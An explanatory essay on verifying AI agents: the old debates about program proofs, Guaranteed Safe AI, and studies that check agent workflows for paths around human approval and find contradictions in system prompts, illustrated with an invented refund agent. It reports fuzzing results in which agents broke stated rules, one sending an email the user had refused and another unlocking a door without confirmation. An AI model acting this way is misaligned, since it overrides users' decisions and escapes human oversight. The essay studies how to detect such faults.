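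For R1, the assumptions might include that money leaves the shop only through the refund tool, that only staff can use staff accounts, and that the payment provider pays once for each request. Suppose the provider retries after a network failure and pays $150 twice. The customer has received $300 without anyone's approval. The proof contains no error, but its assumption that the provider pays once for each request was false.

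Computer scientists had a long and sometimes bitter argument about how much this limits the value of proofs.

#### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues argued that formal verification could never give people much confidence in software. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, use the result and connect it with other work. Mathematicians still make mistakes, and it took eleven years for someone to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture. De Millo and colleagues argued that a program's proof doesn't get this scrutiny because it is too long and dull for anyone to read, and that it may no longer apply if one line of the program changes.

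They also imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, or what happens outside them. The message could even do harm if people remove safeguards because of it. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

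Some readers were delighted, including Allan Pomerantz, a manager of business computing. In a *Letter to the Editor*, he thanked the journal for explaining why he shouldn't wait for proofs that his programs were correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on his letter, he credited the article with some excellent observations but objected that it contrasted sensible engineering without any verification with a view that only the most naive verifiers held.

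The complaint that nobody reads the proofs is much weaker when a small program checks each step. People still have to trust that program and read the statement being proved, but they can skip the 20,000 lines. De Millo and colleagues also thought that fully automatic verification was out of the question. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* disputes this, citing Igor Konnov's safety proof for the Ben-Or protocol in the proof language Lean as a sign of what AI assistance makes feasible. The example doesn't settle the matter, because a single protocol is much tidier than a billing system that changes every week. But if the check is automatic, people can at least repeat it after each change.

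One of their objections still holds. People start with an informal idea of what they need, but a program is formal. Getting from one to the other takes an informal step, which no proof about the program covers.

They were less convincing when they treated verification as worthless unless it covers a whole system. Paulson (2025) rejects that view in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*. The shop could learn something useful by proving that its workflow obeys R1, even though no proof will settle R3, its rule about reasonable complaints.

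#### Programs as physical causes

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

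Ten computer scientists, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, answered Fetzer in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused him of attacking a straw man, since the field did not claim absolute certainty about what happens on hardware. Fetzer replied in the same pages that he was attacking the position of C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders. He denied having called verification useless and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

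Hoare's words support both sides. In one passage quoted in Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), he claims that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it in any given environment. In another, he expects proofs to allow predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", so he accepts that the electronics may fail. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise quoted the first passage without the words about the environment, and a reader complained. Barwise answered that restoring them did not remove the ambiguity, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

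Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of confusing a mathematical description with the thing it describes. He thought Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee a physical outcome, but wrong to be so pessimistic about verification. The same limit applies to all applied mathematics, and engineers still use it. In a letter that Barwise discusses, William Bevier and two colleagues argued similarly that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but that the difference is small enough to allow very accurate predictions.

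Fetzer claimed that nobody can ever verify a real program. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, refutes this by pointing out that a specification may be a statement that is always true. Every program satisfies such a specification, and the proof takes one step. But the specification requires nothing of the program, so the refutation leaves open which useful specifications programs can be proved to meet.

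#### What the description leaves out

Barwise thought that descriptions of computers were fairly good, but that those of their users and surroundings were much worse. Smith had made this his main argument in 1985. In 1960, a missile-warning system raised a false alarm when it picked up radar signals reflected from the rising moon, which its designers had not predicted. Smith argued that if they had proved the program correct, the proof would have shown that it matched their description of the world, in which the moon reflected no signals.

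Smith's everyday example is a traffic light controlled by metal detectors under the road. The lights often fail to respond to cyclists because a bicycle contains too little metal. Any description has to leave things out to be usable, but the computer acts in the real world, which includes everything the description omits. According to Smith, logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a description, but no theory of how the description relates to the world.

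Ladkin (1996) replied in *Limiting Program Verification* that leaving things out need not distort what remains. When we count five oranges in a bowl, the number is arguably a feature of what is in the bowl, so calculations with it are about the oranges themselves. A scale model of an aircraft, by contrast, is a separate object that resembles the real one in some respects. Ladkin also disputed Smith's view that people can specify little about human behaviour. A specification can state that if the operators follow their instructions, the system will behave as required. Making sure that they follow them is harder, but that difficulty is not a defect in the logic.

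In the invented shop, comparing an amount with $200 is much like counting oranges, because the payment request contains a number and the comparison loses nothing as long as the amount is in dollars. Treating a staff account as a person is more like using the model aircraft, because the account stops representing one person as soon as someone shares a password. Ladkin's conditional form shows the shop's owners that they are assuming each account is one person, but it doesn't make the assumption true. They can test some other assumptions while the agent runs, for instance by comparing the provider's payments with the calls to the refund tool each day.

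One can defend verification and still accept Smith's point. Nancy Leveson signed the letter against Fetzer, but in the column egdaylight quotes, she writes that complex physical systems have no complete discrete mathematical models.

### Proofs of safety for AI systems

The same argument has returned with higher stakes. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. They require three components:

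- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to what it does;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If $W$ is the world model, the bound has the form

$$P_W(\text{violation}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

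The subscript means that this is the probability according to $W$, which could differ from the probability in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say $W$ should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too many, but it doesn't have to describe everything.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into listing the threats directly and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Another objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Simplifying the arithmetic by treating the numbers as exact doesn't help, because the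 conclusions may not hold for the rounded numbers a computer uses.

In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also criticises plans to have AI write verified tools instead of building generally capable AI. Once a tool can recommend the best next action, somebody can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Even so, Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to remain one approach among several.

Experience with spacecraft also shows that a proof may cover only a small part of a system. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for software flaws but not for problems with the physics of landing or a defective transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

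Proofs about biology are harder still. Some advocates of verification want machines that make DNA to come with a proof that their products cannot harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Even with a good enough simulation, nobody could measure a body precisely enough to set the starting conditions. Better AI might find proofs faster, but it would still need those measurements and the missing biological knowledge.

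Defenders of the proposals answer that much narrower properties are enough. For example, designers could prove that a machine refuses to make any sequence on a list of dangerous pathogens without simulating anyone's body. They would only need to prove that the machine correctly compares each requested sequence with the list. This is a good answer to the biological objection, but it gives up part of the original promise, because the machine may still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

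Whether an objection succeeds therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Objection | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| This DNA cannot harm people | Nobody can model the body well enough | Yes |
| This machine refuses every sequence on a list | Nobody can model the body well enough | No, because the check only compares sequences |
| The probability of harm is below a stated bound | The world model may be wrong | Yes, unless there is separate evidence for the world model |
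| A large language model will never give a harmful answer | The network is too large to analyse, and "harmful" has no exact definition | Yes |
| The software around a language model never pays more than $200 without approval | The network is too large to analyse | No, because the check allows for any choice by the model |

Even when a claim is narrow, the proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer would have to inspect its circuits to be sure, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot see what is running at the other end. The shop can guard against this mismatch in its own software. When a workflow passes the check, the shop can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and refuse to run any file whose fingerprint differs.

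It cannot do the same with a language model that another company hosts and may replace without notice. The proof of R1 would still hold after a replacement, because it covers any choice the model might make. But if the shop had tested how sensibly the old model judged complaints, it would have to repeat the test on the new one.

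## Checking the agent's workflow and written instructions

Many developers build an agent's workflow as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each permitted move between steps. A program can search every path through this graph before deployment. The written instructions are harder to check because they are prose, which a person or a language model has to interpret before a fixed procedure can check it.

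### The workflow as a graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts incoming email into urgent and normal, drafts replies and sends them. A developer adds a drafting step for normal email but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The agent still replies to urgent email, but it drafts replies to normal email without sending them and gives no error message. Tests that use only urgent email would not reveal the mistake.

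Agentproof is a program that looks for such faults. It reads workflows from four toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and converts them all to one form:

$$G = (V, E, \kappa_V, \kappa_E, T, v_0, V_f)$$

$V$ is the set of nodes and $E$ is the set of edges. $\kappa_V$ assigns each node a type, such as tool, language model, router or human, and $\kappa_E$ does the same for edges, some of which are conditional. $T$ lists the tools that each node calls, $v_0$ is the entry node, and $V_f$ is the set of exit nodes.

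Six deterministic checks then test whether:

1. a path leads from the entry to every exit;
2. every node that the agent can reach has a path to some exit;
3. every node except an exit has an outgoing edge;
4. every edge that leaves a router is conditional;
5. the graph contains at least one human step;
6. every tool node has a declared tool.

The test for outgoing edges detects the forgotten connection in the email agent. These checks took about a tenth of a second on artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes.

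### Searching for a path around approval

The test for a human step only establishes that the graph contains one somewhere. A workflow would pass it if a person approved newsletters and nobody approved payments. Xavier and colleagues therefore offer an optional, stricter version, for which the designers first list the tools they consider sensitive. The program then does the following:

1. Delete every human node from the graph, together with its edges.
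2. Start at the entry and visit every node that is still reachable.
3. Raise an alarm if any of those nodes calls a sensitive tool.

If the search reaches a sensitive tool after the human nodes are gone, the path it took avoids them. If it cannot, every path to that tool in the original graph must go through a human node. With $H$ for the human nodes and $S$ for the sensitive tools, the design passes when

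$$\text{Reach}_{G-H}(v_0) \cap \{v : T(v) \cap S \neq \varnothing\} = \varnothing.$$

When the check fails, the program prints the path it found, so a developer can see where the workflow goes around the person.

A pass does not establish that the person approved the payment. If a developer mistakenly connects both "approve" and "refuse" to the payment step, the design still passes, because the graph records only that an edge joins the human step to the payment.

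### Rules about the order of events

The search can also miss a payment that reuses an old approval. Suppose the payment step has an edge back to itself so that the agent can retry after a network failure. The first payment always comes after a human step, so the design passes, but the agent could pay twice on one approval. Ruling this out requires a rule that a person must approve again between any two payments.

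Agentproof turns such a rule into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. This rule needs three states:

- idle, in which no payment has occurred since the last approval;
- waiting, in which the agent has paid and nobody has approved anything since;
- violated, in which the agent has paid again while waiting.

A payment moves the automaton from idle to waiting, and an approval moves it back. A second payment in the waiting state moves it to violated, where it stays.

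The program then searches the graph and the automaton together. It starts with the pair (entry, idle), follows every edge, and updates the automaton's state along each one. With the retry edge, it finds a path on which a person approves, the agent pays twice, and the automaton ends in the violated state. A graph with $|V|$ nodes and an automaton with $|Q|$ states have at most $|V| \times |Q|$ pairs, so nine nodes and three states give at most 27.

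Designers can easily write a rule of this form that doesn't express what they want. Of the 15 sample policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote, one, labeled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next. An agent that deploys once and never gets approval complies, because there is no second deployment, and so does an agent that always asks afterwards. If the purpose is to stop unapproved deployments, the rule has the order backwards, and checking it perfectly would not help. The rule language has no operator for requiring an earlier event, so the search that deletes human nodes is the better tool here.

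All 15 policies could be expressed using the language's seven forms of rule. As Xavier and colleagues admit, this is weak evidence that the language covers practical needs, because the same team designed the language and wrote the policies.

### Results on 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects. Two of these had dead ends, and in a third, a group of agents took turns brainstorming forever because no path led to the exit. Of the other two, one had a router with an unconditional edge and the other had a tool node with no declared tool.

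Ten workflows failed the requirement for a human step. Whether that is a fault depends on the agent's job, since an agent that only suggests slogans may not need anyone's approval. Xavier and colleagues counted one of the ten as a false alarm and report a precision of 0.75, excluding arguable cases. That implies three clear faults and six arguable cases. They also used the weaker test here, so a workflow with a human step in the wrong place would have passed.

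These figures don't measure how common such faults are in real workflows, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and put known mistakes into them to see whether the program would find them. Measuring that would require a sample of workflows that other people had written for their own purposes.

### What a pass assumes

The checker is sound for the graph because it treats every branch as possible. A pass also holds for the agent if three assumptions are true.

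The graph must match the workflow. Xavier and colleagues tested the conversion on 27 hand-labelled cases, and it identified every node and edge. But those cases were small pieces of code written for testing, and real projects use the toolkits in more varied ways.

The program must also classify each node correctly, and it does this partly by name. In LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the node's name. If a developer calls the step `manager_review`, the program treats it as a language model and raises a false alarm. It would be worse if the program counted an automatic step called `humanize_reply` as a person, because the design might then pass although nobody approves anything. Developers could avoid both mistakes by marking human steps explicitly.

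The third assumption is that the graph stays the same. Some toolkits let a running program add an agent or change the permitted moves, and the earlier check doesn't cover the changed graph.

### Running the checks on the refund agent

The invented shop's workflow has nine nodes. It runs from `start` through `read_complaint`, `look_up_order` and `propose_amount` to a router. The router has one edge to `issue_refund` and another to `staff_approval`. If the staff member agrees, `staff_approval` leads to `issue_refund`; otherwise it leads to `end`. After issuing a refund, the agent goes to `write_log` and then to `end`.

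The reviewer lists `issue_refund` as sensitive and runs the approval search. With `staff_approval` deleted, the program still reaches the refund tool and prints this path:

`start → read_complaint → look_up_order → propose_amount → router → issue_refund`

The path exists, so the alarm is accurate. But R1 requires approval only above $200, and this may be the path the designers built for small refunds. The graph shows that the router's edges are conditional, but not what the conditions are. It would look the same if the router sent refunds of up to $2,000 down the unapproved path, or if somebody had swapped the two edges by mistake. The graph alone cannot show whether the path is a defect or part of the design.

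The reviewer has to look at the router. A fixed check can verify the routing if a line of code compares the refund amount with 200, but not if the router uses a language model to classify refunds as "small".

The shop could also make the graph check useful by splitting the refund tool into two, one that rejects any amount above $200 and one for larger refunds. Only the second would count as sensitive. A pass would then establish that every path to the second tool goes through a person, and the first tool's code would enforce the $200 limit whatever the router did.

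If the shop uses LangGraph, the program would also raise an alarm about the path for large refunds, because `staff_approval` doesn't contain the word "human". The reviewer can dismiss that alarm after looking at the step, or rename the step.

Similar searches answer part of what the reviewer needs to know about R2 and R4:

- Delete `look_up_order` and search for the refund tool. The search fails, so a lookup comes before every payment. But the graph has no separate edge for a lookup that finds nothing, so the agent may carry on and pay anyway.
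- Delete `write_log` and search from the refund tool to `end`. This search also fails, so a run that makes a payment and finishes normally always passes through the log step. A run that crashes after the payment can still leave no entry.

### Contradictions in a coding agent's instructions

A refund agent may have a page of instructions, but a coding agent can have far more. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A system prompt is the standing text that a language model receives before the user's request. The version Mason studied, from February 2026, was 1,490 lines long.

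Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one by hand, by topic and as a command, a prohibition, advice or information. Mason then used five rules to compare the blocks. Deterministic code checked for unclear priorities and word-for-word repetition, a language model checked for overlapping instructions and hidden dependencies, and both checked for direct contradictions. Comparing every pair under every rule would have taken about 15,680 evaluations, but the labels narrowed this to between 100 and 200 relevant pairs.

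The analysis found 21 patterns of interference:

- Four were direct contradictions. The prompt told the agent to use its to-do list tool always and very frequently, but never to use it while saving changes to a project's history or proposing them for review.
- Thirteen were overlaps, where the prompt repeated a requirement in slightly different words. For instance, it told the agent in three places to read a file before editing it. These passages agreed, but a developer could later change one and forget the others.
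- Two were unclear priorities, such as advice to run steps in parallel alongside a procedure with a fixed order.
- Two were hidden dependencies. In planning mode, the agent could not use its file-editing tools, while a general rule barred it from using the command line for the same job.

Mason's claim that a program could have detected 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model holds only if somebody has already labelled the blocks. That labelling is most of the task, because it requires recognising that two differently worded passages concern the same topic and that one of them is a prohibition. Mason was also the only person who labelled the prompt, and the 21 patterns are both the result and the standard for judging it. The study therefore doesn't establish how many faults the method misses or how many false alarms it raises.

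Mason also had language models read the prompts of three coding agents and note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier models' notes and was told not to repeat them. This produced 152 findings for 27 cents. In October 2026, Mason withdrew an earlier claim that human review and agreement between models had guarded against invented findings. Nobody had recorded a verdict on each finding, and the models could hardly confirm findings they had been told not to repeat. A reviewer can use such a list to decide where to look, but somebody has to check each finding.

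One finding concerned Google's Gemini CLI, which has a tool for saving a user's preferences and a separate prompt with instructions for summarising long conversations. The summary template has no field for saved preferences, and Mason concludes that the agent is bound to lose them. Anyone can confirm that the field is missing by reading the template. But reading the prompt cannot establish whether users lose anything, because the surrounding software may load the preferences again from somewhere else.

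### Faults in AGENTS.md files

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked at a larger sample. They collected 100 instruction files from popular open-source projects, 39 named AGENTS.md and 61 named CLAUDE.md, which is the name that Claude Code uses. From 14 articles of advice, they compiled six common faults and searched for each one. Counting lines and revisions was deterministic. For the other four faults, they used the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and one of them reviewed what it flagged.

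| Fault | How they searched | Files flagged | Confirmed on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has 200 lines or more | Line count | 42 | No review |
| Nobody has changed the file since creating it | Revision count | 24 | No review |
| It repeats rules that other tools already enforce | Language model | 62 | 58 |
| It includes instructions for rare tasks | Language model | 35 | 29 |
| It contains contradictory instructions | Language model | 28 | 16 |
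| It mentions a document without explaining its purpose | Language model | 16 | 14 |

They report at least one fault in 91 of the files. That number may be slightly high, because their total of 207 faults includes the 24 that the reviewer rejected.

The two counts are exact, but they are only proxies for what the reviewer wants to know. A file of 250 lines may contain nothing unnecessary, and a short file may need no changes after its first day. The language model checked whether instructions contradict one another, and it was wrong in 12 of 28 cases. The reviewer looked only at what the model had flagged, so the study doesn't estimate how many contradictions the model missed, and an unflagged file may still contain some.

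### Whether the faults matter when the agent runs

A contradiction in an agent's instructions or code may never affect what the agent does. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in 575 agent skills, 488 from public projects and 87 from a benchmark. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Four deterministic checkers compared features such as code structure and data formats, while five checkers based on language models looked for conflicts in meaning. Another language model filtered the findings from those five. Two of the researchers then reviewed the reports and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. About two thirds of the skills had at least one.

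To see what the inconsistencies did, Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks, each around one real inconsistency. They wrote a minimally repaired version of each skill and had three language models attempt every task three times with no skill, with the original and with the repaired version. A deterministic program scored each result by the share of its tests that passed:

| Language model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Runs in which the fault led to failure |
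|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% |

The repairs helped every model on average, but by very different amounts. The models read the skills in 97% of the 441 runs that used the original versions, so they differed mainly in what they did after reading the faulty passage. DeepSeek often started with the wrong approach and then recovered. Even with the faulty skills, the models did much better than with no skills.

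In 41 of the 97 runs where a fault led to failure, the documentation described something that the code didn't do. Qwen's score fell on 14 of the 49 tasks after the repairs, although some of this may be chance because each task had only three attempts.

Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to make agents encounter the faults and chose faults that a program could test for, so the percentages in the last column don't estimate how often faulty skills cause failures in ordinary use. Still, the experiment shows that the number of contradictions in a design is a poor measure of its risk, since the same faults reduced one model's performance six times as much as another's.

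#### Faults that a reading missed

Conversely, an agent can break instructions that look fine. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, searched for such cases by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. From 13,433 skills in a public marketplace, they selected 402 that stated safety rules, could change or delete things, and handled sensitive material. A language model wrote requests that an ordinary user might make and varied them to bring the agent closer to breaking a rule. The agent ran each request three times in an isolated environment.

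The test for a violation is like the search for a path around approval, but it uses a record of what the agent did. For a rule such as "ask before deleting", the program looks for a chain of events from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. This search is deterministic, but a language model first translates the written rules into patterns and labels the recorded events, and it can make mistakes in either step. Li and colleagues also merged the records of the three runs, which could produce a chain that didn't occur in any one run.

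Violations were found in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%). In one case, an agent asked a user to confirm an email, the user refused, and the agent sent it anyway. It reasoned that the user had already agreed by supplying the details. The skill required confirmation but never defined what counted as confirmation. In another case, a smart-home skill required confirmation before unlocking a door, but the agent unlocked it without asking. The confirmation step depended on a person at a keyboard, so it had no effect when an agent ran it.

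The 29.9% is the share of selected skills in which a determined search found at least one violation. The share of ordinary requests that lead to a violation could be far lower. Some of the generated requests included false claims of urgency or permission, which makes them less typical of ordinary users.

Li and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rate how clear and specific the written rules were. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations, it rated every rule as well written. They take this as evidence that only running an agent can reveal many of these faults. One language model's approval of the text does not guarantee that a skill is free of them, but a person or a deterministic check might have caught some that the model missed. For example, a program could have found rules that mentioned scripts missing from the package. Without the same ratings for the 282 skills in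 which the search found no violation, it is also unclear whether well-rated rules are any safer.

### Which instruction was meant

A contradiction between two instructions shows that an agent cannot follow both in every case, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Claude Code's instructions about the to-do list may have been a general rule with an unstated exception, they may have come from two teams that disagreed, or one of them may have been out of date. Each explanation calls for a different correction, and the text alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

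dos Santos and colleagues give a simpler example from a project called inkline. Its instruction file requires new components to go in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, in `packages/components`. A program could find out which folder holds more components. But if the project was moving its files, the emptier folder might be the right one.

Fan and colleagues faced the same problem when they repaired the skills. One skill listed version 6 of a software library in one place and version 7.9.0 as the default in another. When documents conflicted with each other, the researchers had to decide which statement was authoritative, and when documents conflicted with code, they first had to determine "the intended contract". Their scoring programs then tested the results against those decisions. The gains from repair therefore measure how much better the agents matched the researchers' interpretation,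 which may differ from what a skill's author wanted.

Turning the instructions into automatic checks doesn't avoid the choice. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that does this for AGENTS.md files and can block a forbidden command before the agent runs it. Sharma reports 88.3% compliance with the instructions on 300 programming tasks, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had them as text. Language models write the checks, so a check may misrepresent the sentence it came from even if it gives the same result every time. If the system turned inkline's two sentences into two checks, together they would reject a new component in either folder. Sharma leaves unclear instructions outside the system's scope because enforcing them reliably would require "additional author intent".

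The invented shop could end up in the same position. Suppose somebody adds a paragraph to the agent's instructions before Christmas, telling it to pay refunds of up to $250 immediately. R1 still requires approval above $200. A program can compare the two numbers and report with certainty that the instructions conflict. Even if the router's code uses $250, that only shows what somebody built, not which limit the owners intended. The owners may have raised the limit and forgotten to update R1, or an employee may have added the paragraph without asking them.

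The reviewer can keep checking while waiting for the owners to explain which limit they meant. Under either limit, a $150 refund is allowed without approval and a $300 refund requires it, so the reviewer can already check how the workflow handles those. Only the checks on refunds above $200 and up to $250 have to wait.

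## Testing whether a specification says what its authors meant

A rule can misstate what its authors wanted without contradicting any other rule, so searching the instructions for conflicts won't reveal the mistake. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification matches the intention, because the intention exists only in the user's head. A program can still help by finding cases worth asking the user about.

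One of Lahiri's examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given `1, 2, 3, 2, 4`, one programmer might keep a single 2 and return `1, 2, 3, 4`, while another might drop both 2s and return `1, 3, 4`. For a user who wants both 2s gone, Lahiri's specification requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the original list, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the original list be in the result.

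These conditions also accept `1, 1, 3, 4`, because neither limits how often a number may appear in the result, and `4, 3, 1`, because neither restricts the order. The repeated 1 is almost certainly a mistake, but only the user knows whether the order matters.

### Cases to accept and cases to reject

A specification is too strict if it rejects something its authors want, and too loose if it accepts something they don't want. A reviewer can look for both faults before anyone has built the system, using a few inputs for which the user has confirmed the correct output:

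- To find out whether the specification is too strict, the reviewer checks that it accepts every correct output.
- To find out whether it is too loose, the reviewer alters the correct outputs so that they become wrong, and checks that the specification rejects them.
- The reviewer also looks for trivial ways to satisfy it, such as returning nothing or doing nothing.

Expert reviewers missed a trivial solution in another of Lahiri's examples. GPT-4 had written a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, and the reviewers labelled it "strong". The specification was in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and it had two conditions:

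1. Every element of the result is in both input lists.
2. No element appears twice in the result.

The empty list meets both conditions whatever the inputs are. A function that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification, with a valid proof. The conditions restrict what the result may contain, but they never require it to contain anything. If $a$ and $b$ are the input lists and $r$ is the result, the repair is to replace

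$$x \in r \Rightarrow (x \in a \land x \in b)$$

with

$$x \in r \Leftrightarrow (x \in a \land x \in b),$$

so that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

Lahiri's automated test of specifications, published in 2024, found this fault. It also found other specifications that people had mislabelled or damaged by copying and pasting. So a program can find faults that experts overlook, but somebody must still supply examples with the correct answers.

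The same search finds that an agent can trivially satisfy the invented shop's four rules by never paying a refund. Such an agent pays nothing above $200 without approval, leaves no refund out of the log, and never refunds an unreasonable complaint or an order that doesn't exist. This works because all four rules limit refunds without requiring any. If the owners want customers to get their money back, they need to add a rule stating when the agent must pay.

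### Five refunds of $190

R1, the rule that a refund above $200 needs a person's approval, sets a condition on each payment. If $a_i$ is the amount of payment $i$, the rule is

$$a_i > 200 \Rightarrow \text{a person approved payment } i \text{ beforehand}.$$

Suppose a customer of the invented shop returns goods worth $950, and the agent issues five refunds of $190. No refund is above $200, so R1 accepts all five, and the agent has refunded $950 without anyone's approval.

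If the owners meant the limit to cover everything paid on one order, they should have written

$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_i > 200 \Rightarrow \text{a person approved payment } i \text{ beforehand},$$

where the payments are those on that order, from the earliest to the latest. The agent could then pay the first $190 by itself. Another $190 would bring the total to $380, so it would need approval.

#### Computing a looseness score

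The reviewer can compare the two versions of R1 by counting how many wrong outputs each one accepts:

$$L = \frac{\text{altered outputs that the specification accepts}}{\text{altered outputs tried}}$$

A score of 0 means that the specification accepted none of the altered outputs. Lahiri reports the reverse, the share that it rejects.

The reviewer starts from a record that the owners consider correct: a member of staff approves a refund of $950, and the agent then pays it once. Here are five altered records, all of which the invented owners say are wrong:

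| Altered record | R1 for each refund | R1 for each order |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $950 with no approval | Rejects | Rejects |
| The agent pays $950 and a member of staff approves it an hour later | Rejects | Rejects |
| Another program approves the $950, and the agent pays it | Rejects | Rejects |
| The agent pays five refunds of $190 with no approval | Accepts | Rejects |
| A member of staff approves $250, and the agent pays $950 | Accepts | Accepts |

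The per-refund version of R1 has a looseness score of 0.4 (2/5), and the per-order version has a score of 0.2 (1/5). Both accept the last record because R1 requires an approval but doesn't require it to cover the amount paid. Adding that requirement to the per-order version would lower its score to 0.

The score depends heavily on which records the reviewer tries. Suppose the reviewer adds ten records in which the agent pays various sums above $200 without approval. The per-refund version of the rule rejects all ten, so its score falls from 0.4 to 2/15, about 0.13, although nobody has improved the rule. Lahiri recommends alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems actually make. This is good advice, but a shop with a new agent may not yet know what those mistakes will be.

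An altered output may also be acceptable. In the common-elements example, a user who doesn't care about order would want the specification to accept `3, 2` as well as `2, 3`. The reviewer therefore has to confirm with the user that each altered output is wrong before faulting the specification for accepting it.

#### What a perfect score leaves out

Even a score of 0 covers only the cases that somebody listed. The repaired version of R1 still lets the agent pay $190 on each of five orders from the same customer, which again comes to $950 without approval. The agent could also refund $150 for a $40 kettle, since none of the shop's four rules compares the refund with the price. Neither case was among the five tested, so neither could affect the score. Adding them would help, but more than one rule fits any finite list of cases.

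Repairing a loose rule can also make it too strict. Suppose a member of staff has approved a $250 refund, and the shop then finds it owes the customer another $5 for postage. Under the per-order version of the rule, the total is now $255, so the $5 also needs a person's approval. The owners may not want anyone to spend time on that. A repaired rule may reject correct behaviour, just as tests in some software benchmarks reject working solutions, so the reviewer should rerun all the cases after each repair, including those the rule must accept.

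A loose specification is still better than none. R1, applied to each refund, catches three of the five altered records. Lahiri also describes an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Language models wrote conditions that the programs' outputs should meet, and these caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that an older tool for inferring such conditions had missed.

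### Asking about cases that separate the readings

The owners can't judge thousands of records, so the reviewer should choose cases whose answers reveal the most. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, does this for code:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs from the user's request.
2. TiCoder looks for an input on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the user that input with one possible output and asks whether the output is correct. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.
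4. It runs the candidates and discards those that conflict with the answer.

For example, a user asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder shows the user a test in which `1, 2, 2` and `2, 2, 3` give `2, 2`. The user rejects it, which rules out every program that keeps the repeated 2.

In a study published in 2024, 15 professional developers used TiCoder on problems from coding benchmarks. They judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without the tool, and reported less mental effort. The early result is encouraging, but the study was small and was run by TiCoder's creators. Benchmark problems also have settled answers, so designers who are still working out what they want may find TiCoder's questions much harder.

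The invented shop's reviewer can use the same method without any special software. The $200 limit might apply to each refund, to each order or to each customer, and two questions are enough to tell these readings apart:

| The limit applies to | Two refunds of $150 on one order, no approval | $150 on each of a customer's two orders, no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund | Allowed | Allowed |
| Each order | Not allowed | Allowed |
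| Each customer | Not allowed | Not allowed |

These questions are also easier to answer than "is R1 correct?", since the owners only have to imagine a customer and decide what should happen. But the answers identify the right reading only if it is in the table. The owners may have meant a limit on what each customer receives in a month, and their answers to the two questions would not reveal that. The owners may also disagree about what they meant, or may never have thought about it.

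### Systems that nobody has fully specified

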